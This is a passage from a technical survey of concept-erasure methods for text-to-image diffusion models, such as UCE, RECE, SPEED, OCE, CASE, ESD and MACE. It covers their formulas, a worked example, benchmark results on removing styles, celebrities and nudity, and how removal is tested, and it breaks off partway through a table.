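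The software repeats this calculation for the key matrix and the value matrix of every cross-attention layer. The calculation uses only the old weights and the text vectors of the listed concepts, so the developer does not have to collect or generate images.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the text space. Each concept adds at most one dimension, so a list of fewer than 768 concepts is not enough. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial protected vectors, one along each coordinate axis. If these are the only protected vectors and each has weight $\lambda$, the formula reduces to TIME's.

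The anchor depends on the target. For the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, the anchor can be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. If a concept's name takes several tokens, UCE matches the last token of the target with the last token of the anchor.

### A worked example

Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers and that $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants to send the target, (1, 0), to (0, 0). The developer also protects two vectors: (0, 1), which is at right angles to the target, and (0.8, 0.6), a related concept that points mostly the same way as the target.

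Since $v$ is zero, the first bracket contains only the protected concepts. The second also contains the target:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.32 & 0.24 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix only partly removes the target, sending it to (0.32, 0), which is 32 percent of its original length. It also damages the related concept, which becomes (0.4, 0.6) and loses half of its first coordinate even though it was on the protected list. Even (0, 1) changes slightly, to (0.24, 1), because the formula partly offsets the related concept's loss by adding some of the second coordinate to the first.

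This result has a total squared error of 0.32, the lowest possible under the objective. Deleting the first coordinate would remove the target completely but give an error of 0.64, all from the related concept. Leaving the matrix unchanged would give an error of 1. A developer who cares more about removal can give the protected concepts less weight. If they have a tenth of the weight, the target keeps about 4 percent of its length, but the related concept shrinks to (0.24, 0.6).

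The example exaggerates the conflict by putting three concepts into two dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a matrix could fit a short list of concepts exactly if their vectors were independent. The 768 artificial vectors make an exact fit impossible, and overlap between real text vectors increases the errors. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that text vectors share a large common component, so weakening the response to one concept without protecting others also weakens the response to unrelated prompts.

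Zhang, Cheng and colleagues stated this as a theorem in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a 2026 paper for the computer vision conference CVPR. When the target moves, a protected vector must move at least a minimum distance, which increases with the overlap between them. In the example, the target moves by 0.68 and the related concept by 0.40, or 59 percent as far, which is exactly the theorem's minimum.

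### How much UCE can remove

UCE worked well on single objects. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten objects from Stable Diffusion one at a time, including a church, a golf ball and a parachute, and ran an image classifier on the generated pictures. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 2.6 percent on the removed object and rose from 78.2 to 79.8 percent on the other nine. With the fine-tuning method ESD, accuracy was 12.6 percent on the removed object and 63.2 percent on the others. UCE preserved the other objects even though Gandikota and colleagues did not protect them in this test, so the ten objects' vectors probably overlap little in the directions the edit changes.

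Removing many styles at once was harder. From a list of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues removed some and protected all the rest. The CLIP-Score on ordinary captions fell from 31.3 before the edit to 30.1 after they removed 100 artists and 21.1 after they removed 500. FID worsened from 14.5 to 15.1 and then to 72.4. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability. But every artist they added to the removal list also came off the protected list, so the test doesn't show how much of the damage came from weaker protection. In another test, they removed only ten artists but had to protect at least 500 others to keep the remaining styles almost unchanged.

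For nudity, UCE reduced the number of flagged images on the I2P prompts by 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD. After the edit, the word "nudity" by itself produces landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but many I2P prompts do not contain that word.

### Repeating the search and the edit

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced RECE in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to address the incomplete removal. RECE starts with a UCE edit, then searches for text vectors that still produce the target in the edited model. It applies UCE's formula again with these vectors as the new targets, and repeats the cycle. Both the search and the edit have exact solutions, so the whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE on the same graphics card.

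Ordinary pictures became noticeably worse when Gong and colleagues removed whatever vectors the search found. They therefore added a penalty that favours short vectors, since removing a shorter vector changes the weights less. They also limited the number of rounds. For nudity, the vectors found in the first three rounds still produced nude images, but those from later rounds did not, so removing the later ones would only have harmed the model. For an artist's style, one round was enough.

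Gong and colleagues generated one image for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted exposed body parts. They found 646 in the original model's images, 186 in UCE's and 66 in RECE's. For ordinary captions, RECE's images differed somewhat more from the original model's than UCE's did, with an FID of 2.82 against 1.82. RECE also lowered the average success rate of three hostile-prompt tests from 64 to 48 percent.

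The search could find only what the model associated with the starting word. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the original model with the prompt "nudity" and counted 89 female body parts and one male. As a result, RECE reduced the number of female body parts on the I2P prompts from 204 to 8, but male body parts only from 56 to 10. A developer could check for such a bias before editing by looking at what the model draws for the target's name.

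Gong and colleagues removed the styles of Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan separately and used LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference between images, to measure how much the pictures changed. After the removal of Van Gogh's style, pictures in that style changed by 0.31 with RECE and 0.25 with UCE, while those in other artists' styles changed by 0.08 with RECE and 0.05 with UCE. RECE removed more of Van Gogh's style but also affected the other artists' styles slightly more.

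### Edits that cannot affect protected concepts

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the damage to protected concepts. UCE adds the errors on protected concepts to those on the targets, so its solution can damage a protected concept if this improves the removal. SPEED instead allows only changes $\Delta$ to the matrix that satisfy $\Delta c_j = 0$ for every protected concept vector $c_j$. It finds the directions at right angles to all the protected vectors, called the null space, and confines the change to those directions.

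The size of the null space limits this method. Its dimension is 768 minus the number of independent protected vectors, so each additional protected concept leaves less room for removing the target. In the worked example, the two protected concepts already span the plane, so the weights cannot change at all. If the developer protects only (0.8, 0.6), an exact null-space edit can send the target to (0, 0) and leave (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. However, it also sends (0, 1) to (1.33, 1), because the guarantee covers only the protected concepts.

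An earlier method for language models dealt with the shrinking null space by also using directions that the protected concepts occupy only slightly. Li and colleagues found that this damages the protected concepts when the list is long. SPEED instead selects what goes on the list:

1. It calculates an edit with no protection and measures how far this would move each concept on the developer's list. It keeps only the concepts that move more than the average.
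2. It adds variants of those concepts, made with small random changes in directions to which the matrix hardly responds. The variants therefore stay close in meaning to the originals.
3. It requires the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, since both take part in generating every image.

To test these steps, Li and colleagues removed Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared pictures in four other painters' styles before and after. The FID between the two sets was 50.4 with the plain null-space method and 29.4 with all three additions. Choosing which concepts to protect accounted for about half of the improvement.

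SPEED also protects similar characters better than UCE does. When only Snoopy was removed, the FID for Hello Kitty was 21.7 with SPEED and 27.9 with UCE. When Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob were removed together, it was 26.2 with SPEED and 38.2 with UCE. RECE lowered the CLIP-Score for Snoopy from 28.5 in the original model to 18.4, while SPEED lowered it to 23.5. Li and colleagues argue that SPEED's pictures already no longer show Snoopy and that lowering the score further only does more damage. They also demonstrated SPEED on two customised versions of Stable Diffusion, on SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3.

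### Calculating the anchor as well

Double Projections, by Zhang and colleagues, also confines the change to the null space, but it calculates the anchor instead of leaving the choice entirely to the developer. The developer lists several safe concepts, and the method uses its first projection to find the anchor, the combination of their vectors closest to the target. A nearby anchor requires a smaller change to the weights, which also limits side effects on concepts that nobody listed.

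The second projection calculates the edit. Let $c$ be the target's vector, $c^{*}$ the anchor's, and $U$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the null space. With $x = U^{T}c$, the part of the target that lies in the null space, the change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_{\text{old}}\,(c^{*} - c)\,x^{T}}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}\,U^{T}$$

This change adds exactly the difference between the anchor's output and the target's when applied to $c$, and adds zero when applied to a protected vector. If the target lies almost entirely within the space of the protected concepts, $x$ is short, and dividing by its squared length makes the change large. This is why (0, 1) moved so far in the worked example. A developer can avoid such a large change by protecting fewer concepts, or by using only the main directions of the protected set, which makes the protection somewhat less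 exact.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the same ten objects as UCE, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifier's average accuracy on the removed object fell from 85.9 to 0.8 percent, and its accuracy on the others fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, accuracy on the removed object fell to 7.8 percent, and accuracy on the others fell by 6.7 points. UCE's average for removed objects depends heavily on two of them. One is the golf ball, for which accuracy was still 56 percent after removal. Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8 percent for the same object, so UCE's results clearly vary with the set-up.

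Double Projections had a smaller advantage over UCE on five painters' styles, leaving 11.7 percent of the target style compared with 14.5 percent for UCE. Neither method did much harm to other styles. On the newer model Flux, where Zhang and colleagues edited embedding layers instead of attention layers, Double Projections lowered accuracy on the removed object from 90.6 to 1.0 percent and on the other objects by 0.6 points. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it took 7.4 seconds to remove a concept, about as long as UCE.

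Zhang and colleagues explain why there are losses among protected objects despite the guarantee. The method guarantees exact protection only for the vector listed for, say, "church". The vector that reaches the denoiser also depends on the word's position and the rest of the prompt, so the concept itself is protected only approximately.

Better formulas cannot fully separate concepts that the model entangles. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that such cases involve a trade-off between removing one concept and preserving the others, whichever image classifier is used to detect the concept being removed.

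### Rotating the weights

UCE, SPEED and Double Projections all add a correction to the old matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, an ICML paper, that this is the wrong kind of change. They modified Stable Diffusion's key and value matrices in three ways and compared the effects on a picture of a cat. Halving all the weights hardly affected the cat. Rotating a whole layer's outputs together changed what the model drew. Rotating the columns of a matrix independently ruined the picture.

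They conclude that a concept's meaning depends on the direction of the weights, while the model's general ability depends on the angles between them. If so, the edit in the worked example might not remove the target at all, because it leaves the target with 32 percent of its length in its old direction. The experiment is only suggestive, since it used one concept and shrank every concept's output equally, not just the target's.

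Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them. For a single target, $Q$ minimises

$$\lVert Q W_{\text{old}}\, c - W_{\text{old}}\, c^{*} \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert Q W_{\text{old}}\, c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert_2^2$$

This is a standard problem with an exact solution, but the objective still involves a compromise. If the target is (1, 0), the anchor (0.8, 0.6) and the one protected concept (0, 1), the anchor is 37 degrees from the target and the best rotation turns everything by about 18 degrees. The target moves halfway to the anchor, and the protected concept moves just as far. A real matrix has hundreds of dimensions, so a rotation can more easily turn one direction while holding others nearly still. A rotation also cannot send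 a target to zero, so OCE always needs a nonzero anchor.

When there are many targets, matching each one to its own anchor creates conflicts, so OCE treats the targets as a group and discourages their outputs from pointing in directions unrelated to the anchors. It still protects concepts one by one and adds general protection calculated from the words in 30,000 ordinary captions. This preparation takes three seconds, and a developer can reuse it for later removals. When Sun and colleagues removed 100 celebrities, a face-recognition program still identified 3.4 percent of them with the group objective and 7.6 percent with individual matching.

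Li and colleagues had run nearly the same celebrity test for SPEED in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 celebrities to remove and another 100 to keep. The table shows the share of images in which the program recognised the celebrity. The table includes MACE, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes as a hybrid because it trains a small adapter for each concept and then merges the adapters with a formula.

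| Method | Removed celebrities, Li and colleagues | Kept celebrities, Li and colleagues | Removed celebrities, Sun and colleagues | Kept celebrities, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2% | 89.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.2% | 92.7% |
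| OCE | not tested | not tested | 3.4% | 94.4% |

The two groups agree that RECE ruins the model at this scale and that SPEED does not. They report opposite failures for UCE. In Li and colleagues' test, it removed all the targets but also most of the people it should have kept, while in Sun and colleagues' test, it left more than half of the targets recognisable. Different weights on the protected concepts could produce this difference, as they did in the worked example. A single published score for UCE is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used.

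OCE removed the 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 5 seconds for SPEED and about half an hour for MACE. Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's time excludes preparing its protected list.

They also removed five everyday categories one at a time, including aeroplanes, cats and deer. OCE left an average of 4.6 percent recognisable, MACE 8.3, UCE 14.0 and SPEED 21.8. SPEED nearly eliminated cats but left 58 percent of aeroplanes recognisable, possibly because it confines its edits so strictly. On the I2P prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 52 to 11 percent with OCE, and to 5 percent when Sun and colleagues added RECE's repeated search.

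In demonstrations, OCE also removed a cartoon character, a painter's style, a celebrity and nudity from Flux by editing the embedding layers. OCE steers the targets as a group, so a removed concept may turn into something between the target and the anchor. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes OCE less suitable for replacing one concept with another specific one.

### Finding the concept in the denoiser's activations

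All these methods identify the target by its text vectors, which come from a few short phrases, or in RECE's case from a search that starts with them. But a prompt can describe the target in very different words. In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the concept in the outputs of the cross-attention layers, which depend on the emerging image as well as the prompt. Different descriptions of Van Gogh's style may therefore be more similar there than in the text encoder.

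To test this, they used six short prompts for each target and found the main directions in the text vectors and, separately, in the cross-attention outputs. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of directions to distinguish the target from similar concepts, and tested both classifiers on prompts with more varied wording. The classifier that used cross-attention outputs recognised about five times as many of the target prompts as the one that used text vectors. The result held for styles, fictional characters and celebrities.

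Their method, CASE (Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure), turns these directions into an edit as follows:

1. The model runs ten denoising steps on each of the six target prompts, from ten different random starts. The software records the output of every cross-attention layer, averaged over the image.
2. It does the same with prompts for the concepts to keep.
3. For each layer, it finds the directions that account for at least 95 percent of the variation in the target's outputs, and likewise for the kept concepts. $P_F$ and $P_R$ are the matrices that project a vector onto the target's directions and the kept concepts' directions.
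4. It multiplies the layer's key and value matrices by $I - P_F(I - P_R)$.

The last expression removes the kept concepts' directions from a vector, finds the part of the remainder that lies along the target's directions, and subtracts only that part from the original vector. A vector that lies entirely within the kept concepts' directions is therefore unchanged. With the target (1, 0) and only (0.8, 0.6) on the kept list, the related concept stays intact, but the target keeps 64 percent of its length. Under the same conditions, the null-space edit removed the target completely but sent (0, 1) to (1.33, 1). CASE sends it to (0.48, 1), so it removes less of the target but causes less damage elsewhere. Because cross-attention outputs are mixtures of values, it is clear how to edit the value matrix, but less clear why the same operation should suit the key matrix.

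Moon and colleagues removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time, and tested each removal on 10,000 prompts with varied wording. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of images that still showed the target concept, and the second is the share that correctly showed other concepts of the same kind. Nudity has no other concepts of its kind, so its second figure is a score for concepts with similar text vectors. CURE, a method with a similar formula, takes its directions from the text encoder.

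| Target | Original model | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three painters' styles | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 42.7% / 58.7% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
| Three fictional characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 46.3% / 58.3% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
| Three celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 48.2% / 58.9% | 10.2% / 60.7% |
| Nudity | 37.7% / 60.9% | 19.6% / 57.1% | 26.3% / 57.4% | 1.6% / 40.2% |

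The comparison with CURE is the best evidence for using cross-attention outputs, because CASE and CURE differ mainly in where their directions come from. CASE left far less of every target concept than CURE did, and it preserved other concepts slightly better except when the target was nudity. UCE removed characters and celebrities more completely than CASE, presumably because prompts for them usually include the name, but it did more harm to similar concepts. CASE was better than UCE on both measures for styles.

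Moon and colleagues also removed up to 100 styles at once and applied the method to SDXL and Flux. CASE needs more preparation than a formula based on text vectors alone. For one painter, with six prompts for the target and six for each of nine concepts to keep, the model must complete 600 short generation runs before the calculation begins.

The nudity edit used 50 prompts from I2P and no list of concepts to keep. Without such a list, $P_R$ is zero and the edit removes everything along the target's directions. This explains both the very low 1.6 percent and the drop from 60.9 to 40.2 percent for similar concepts.

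## Removing a concept by fine-tuning the image generator

Fine-tuning can change any weight in the denoiser, because it needs only a loss to minimize. A closed-form edit is limited to weights for which a formula exists, such as the matrices that multiply the text vectors. Fine-tuning is slower, however, taking minutes or hours when a closed-form edit takes seconds.

### Training a model to move away from a concept

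ESD trains one copy of the denoiser while a second copy keeps the original weights $\theta_0$. Gandikota and colleagues start from the images that the edited model should produce. If $P_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model generates image $x$, and $P_0(c|x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c$, the edited model should follow

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

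Images that clearly show the concept have a large denominator, so they become rare. The exponent $\eta$, called the guidance strength, determines how rare. By Bayes' rule, $P_0(c|x)$ is proportional to $P_0(x|c)/P_0(x)$. Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_0(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_0(x|c) - \nabla \log P_0(x)\right]$$

A denoiser's noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient, apart from a scale factor. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the target for training:

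$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The bracket is the same direction as in classifier-free guidance, but with a minus sign in front. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the average of $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$. To remove Van Gogh, one training step runs as follows:

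1. The copy in training starts from random noise and partly denoises it with the prompt "Van Gogh".
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt "Van Gogh" and once with an empty prompt.
3. The software combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The copy in training makes its own prediction for "Van Gogh", and its weights move slightly to bring that prediction closer to the target.

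Each of the 1,000 steps uses one latent, and the models supply all the training material.

In the earlier guidance example, the empty prompt gave 0.2 and the astronaut prompt gave 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, ESD trains the model to predict 0.1 for the astronaut prompt. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, guidance at 7.5 now gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.1 = −0.55, compared with 0.95 before training. Ordinary guidance therefore amplifies the push away from the concept.

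A larger $\eta$ removes more of the concept but does more damage. When Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with $\eta$ at 1, 3 and 10, they eliminated 83, 88 and 92 percent of cases, while a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7, 14 and 34 percent. The small gains in removal above $\eta = 1$ came with much larger losses in accuracy, which is a good reason to use the weakest setting.

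### Which layers to train

ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the words in the prompt. ESD-u trains all the other layers of the denoiser, which help produce a concept even when the prompt does not name it.

The dependence on words is an advantage when removing a named style. ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style mainly from prompts containing his name, while ESD-u also removed features of it from other artists' pictures. In one study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by a particular living artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly higher than real works by similar artists. The score was 1.12 after ESD-x removed that artist's style and 2.92 after it removed a different artist's, so removing one style did some damage to others.

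Nudity often appears without any explicit word in the prompt, so Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove it. The number of images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts fell from 796 to 134, though their later UCE paper reported a smaller reduction for ESD. On I2P's sexual prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 35 percent to 23 percent with ESD-x and to 12 percent with ESD-u, using $\eta = 3$ for both versions.

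*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that nudity removal requires training those other layers. Its method, SDD, trained only cross-attention and left much less nudity than ESD-x. SDD trains the model's prediction for the concept to match its prediction for the empty prompt, which is ESD's target with $\eta$ set to zero. The paper suggests that ESD-x may have done poorly because of its negative target. If so, the case for ESD-u is weaker than it looks, especially since *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-u can badly degrade other concepts.

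ESD-u also worked poorly on some objects. After Gandikota and colleagues removed "church", a classifier still recognised churches in 54 percent of the images, because the model mostly left out the crosses but still drew the rest of the church. Removing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but reduced the classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects from 76 to 49 percent.

### Redirecting the concept to an anchor

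ESD's training target specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for turning the removed concept into unrelated content and for disturbing the layout of other pictures. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues introduce Concept Ablation, which lets the developer choose a replacement concept, called an anchor. For example, it trains the model to make the same prediction for "Grumpy Cat", a famous cat, as for the anchor "cat".

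First, ChatGPT writes 200 prompts containing "cat", and the model generates 1,000 images from them. The software then replaces "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. If $a$ is the original prompt and $c$ the altered one, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t \left\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, a)\big) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a cat image with added noise, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The "stop gradient" operation $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so training moves the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" toward the anchor's and not the reverse. The model being trained makes both predictions, so no second copy has to be kept in memory. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", Kumari and colleagues also add the ordinary diffusion loss on the cat images to preserve the model's ability to generate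 normal cats.

They tried ordinary training on "Grumpy Cat" prompts paired with pictures of other cats, but this took twice as many steps and sometimes worked less well. The follow-up study *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) left this version out for the same reasons. Maximising the model's error on the target, as Fuchi and Takagi do in the text encoder, eventually produced noisy pictures and harmed related concepts.

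Concept Ablation also works on single images that a model has memorised. When Kumari and colleagues trained the whole denoiser, the share of near-copies across eight such images fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent. Removing styles worked less well. After they removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, as it did after the text-encoder edit by Basu and colleagues, and pictures in Monet's style became slightly worse. A developer can also remove the painting's title, but only after someone notices that it still produces the painting.

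### Training only the most influential weights

Both methods choose whole groups of layers in advance. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, choose individual weights by measuring how strongly each one affects the model's predictions for the target. They compute the gradient of the diffusion loss $\ell$ on images of the target and build a mask:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta)\right|_{\theta=\theta_0} \geq \gamma\right)$$

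The mask is 1 for weights whose gradient is at least $\gamma$ in size and 0 for the rest, which stay frozen. With $\gamma$ set to the median gradient size, SalUn can change half of the weights.

The training resembles Concept Ablation. For nudity, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images of nude people and 800 of clothed people, and trained the model to treat the prompt for nude people like the prompt for clothed people. The mask's effect was clearest in tests on a small image generator, where a random mask produced noisy pictures and damaged other classes. Training 90 percent of the weights removed aeroplanes but harmed image quality, while training 10 percent did not remove them.

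On the ten objects from the ESD tests, SalUn removed the target from 99.82 percent of images, only slightly more than ESD's 99.40 percent. Surprisingly, Fan and colleagues found churches in only 1.4 percent of images after using ESD to remove them, far below the 54 percent in the original ESD paper. Published results for fine-tuning clearly depend on the set-up, as they did for UCE.

SalUn computes its mask once, before training. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) found that the set of relevant weights changes at every step, so the mask soon goes out of date. Their method reselects the weights during training. They report up to 22 times fewer steps than earlier methods and attack success rates up to 14 times lower.

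### Merging small adapters for many concepts

Removing 100 concepts one after another can undo earlier removals, and training on all of them together makes them interfere. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, train each removal separately and combine the results with a formula. The method has three stages:

1. A closed-form edit deals with the words around the target. In "an airplane over the city", the vectors for the later words also contain information about the airplane. The edit gives those words the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead, and leaves the word "airplane" itself alone.
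2. For each target, the original model generates eight images, and a segmentation program marks where the target appears. Training then reduces the attention that those areas pay to the target's name. It changes only an adapter, $W + BD$, where $B$ and $D$ are narrow matrices. For a 768 × 320 matrix $W$ with 245,760 numbers, an adapter of rank 4 has only 4,352.
3. A second formula finds one matrix that reproduces each adapter's output for its own target and the original output for everything else.

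The last stage avoids simple averaging, which weakens every adapter. Averaging also caused trouble for Lee and colleagues when they merged six text encoders.

MACE trains mostly on the later, less noisy steps of generation. Early steps form a vague face that could belong to anyone, so changing them to remove the actor Paul Walker could also affect other people called Paul. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on later steps helps little when the targets' names do not overlap. MACE's results in the celebrity tests described earlier support its overall design.

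### Finding the concept's features first

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to decide what to change. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features often correspond to something recognisable, unlike single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things.

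The software runs 50 prompts that include the concept and others that don't, then scores each feature by how much larger its share of the total activation is when the concept is present. It selects the cross-attention block (a group of layers in the denoiser) that contains the highest-scoring feature, and keeps the features that score at least a fifth as high as that one. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, nudity had two such features, churches had eight and parachutes had nine.

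Next, the software multiplies those features by a negative number and converts the result back into the form of the block's normal output. Xiahou and colleagues train only that block to produce the corrected output, and to keep its old output for other prompts. Since they record the block's inputs in advance, they don't have to run the rest of the model during training. This shortened training from 1,250 to 670 seconds, and lower-precision arithmetic reduced it to under three minutes.

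The table gives averages for nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. "Removed" is the share of images in which a classifier did not find the target, and FID measures the change in unrelated images. SAEUron also uses sparse autoencoders, but applies them during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo, one step: removed | FID | Stable Diffusion 1.4: removed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
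| ESD | 17.2% | 0.6 | 73.3% | 87.0 |
| UCE | 41.5% | 21.2 | 66.2% | 65.1 |
| SAEUron | 43.7% | 27.9 | 97.4% | 266.8 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 80.0% | 29.8 | 95.4% | 82.3 |

The unedited SDXL-Turbo scored 17.8 percent, so ESD had essentially no effect on it. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this to ESD's reliance on many denoising steps, whereas SDXL-Turbo may take only one. Their own method removed parachutes from only 46 percent of one-step images, and it sometimes removed the whole person along with the nudity.

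Its advantage may also come partly from tuning, because Xiahou and colleagues chose the negative factor separately for each concept, from −5 to −9 on SDXL-Turbo and from −15 to −120 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The single block is also larger than the method's name suggests. It holds 13.6 percent of the denoiser's weights, about the same share as UCE changes. The method also needs sparse autoencoders for the model it edits. These already existed for the models tested, but someone would have to train them for a new design.

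### What fine-tuning costs and when it is worth it

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) measured several methods on the same graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, and included the time for preparing data.

| Method | Time | Peak memory | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1 minutes | 6.6 GB | names of targets, anchors and protected concepts |
| Concept Ablation | 59.6 minutes | 10.8 GB | an anchor, 200 prompts and 1,000 generated images |
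| ESD | 106.0 minutes | 17.4 GB | the target's name |
| MACE | 137.1 minutes | 11.5 GB | names, and eight generated images with masks per target |

Kumari and colleagues say Concept Ablation takes about five minutes per concept, but most of its time goes into generating images. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) lists 9,290 seconds of data preparation and 1,120 seconds of training for ten concepts. It lists 535 seconds for MACE across the same two stages, far less than the benchmark's 137 minutes. One-time preparation might account for some of that gap. ESD's time also depends on its settings. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) ran ESD-x for 200 steps instead of 1,000, at ten times the learning rate.

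ESD took about a thousand times as long as UCE, but it still finished in under two hours on one card, a tiny fraction of the time needed to retrain the model. A company that owns a model can easily do this for a few important concepts. The difference in speed matters more if thousands of artists ask to opt out, as Kumari and colleagues believe every creator should be able to do. For names of artists, celebrities and characters, the better closed-form edits also work well enough that fine-tuning adds little.

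The case for using more compute is stronger for nudity. *EraseFlow* (2025) reports that MMA-Diffusion, a fixed set of hostile prompts, succeeded 37.8 percent of the time against UCE, 11.0 percent against ESD and 5.4 percent against MACE. But UCE did slightly better than ESD on another fixed set, and prompts tailored to each model succeeded 87 percent of the time against UCE, 79 percent against ESD and 73 percent against MACE. Newer formulas such as RECE, which removed most nudity within seconds, have probably also narrowed the gap.

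Ordinary fine-tuning therefore gives little protection against a determined user for the computation it takes. The extra computation helps much more when the training includes hostile prompts. AdvUnlearn, which trains this way and takes about 22 hours, lowered the attack success rate to 17 percent in the same tailored test.

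## Testing whether the concept is gone and what else was damaged

A removal score means little unless the developer also measures what the model can still generate, because a model that produced only noise would pass every test for nudity. Both measurements depend on prompts, classifiers and thresholds that differ from paper to paper, and some of these tools produce badly wrong results.

### The order of the tests

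A developer should run every test on the unedited model first, to have something to compare the edited model with. The edited model then gets the same prompts, with the same random starting noise, in this order:

1. Plain prompts that name the target, such as "An image of a cat in Van Gogh style". If these still produce the target, the edit has failed and the other tests can wait.
2. Indirect prompts that lead to the target without naming it, such as "starry night painting". For nudity, most researchers use I2P.
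3. Hostile prompts. Sets such as MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell contain the same prompts for every model. Another test, UnlearnDiffAtk, tailors its prompts to the model under test.
4. Related concepts, such as Monet's style after the removal of Van Gogh's.
5. Unrelated concepts, such as dogs and towers.
6. Ordinary captions, usually from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, to measure image quality.

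In the second step, I2P scores depend on which prompts are used. The prompts cover seven kinds of harm, and only 931 of them are labeled "sexual", so the same model gets a lower, better-looking score on the whole set than on the sexual prompts alone. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lee and colleagues reported 17.8 percent on the whole set and 24.8 percent on the sexual prompts.

### Turning images into scores

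Each UnlearnCanvas prompt combines a style with an object, as in "A Rabbits image in Cartoon style". The benchmark's classifier then names both in each picture, which gives three scores:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images from prompts for the target in which the classifier does not find the target.
- In-domain retention is the share of images of other concepts of the same kind that the classifier names correctly. If the target is a style, these are the other styles.
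- Cross-domain retention is the same share for concepts of a different kind. If the target is a style, these are the objects.

For hostile prompts, the attack success rate is the share that still produce the unwanted content. With made-up counts for the removal of Van Gogh's style, the scores are:

| Test | Images | Classifier's result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
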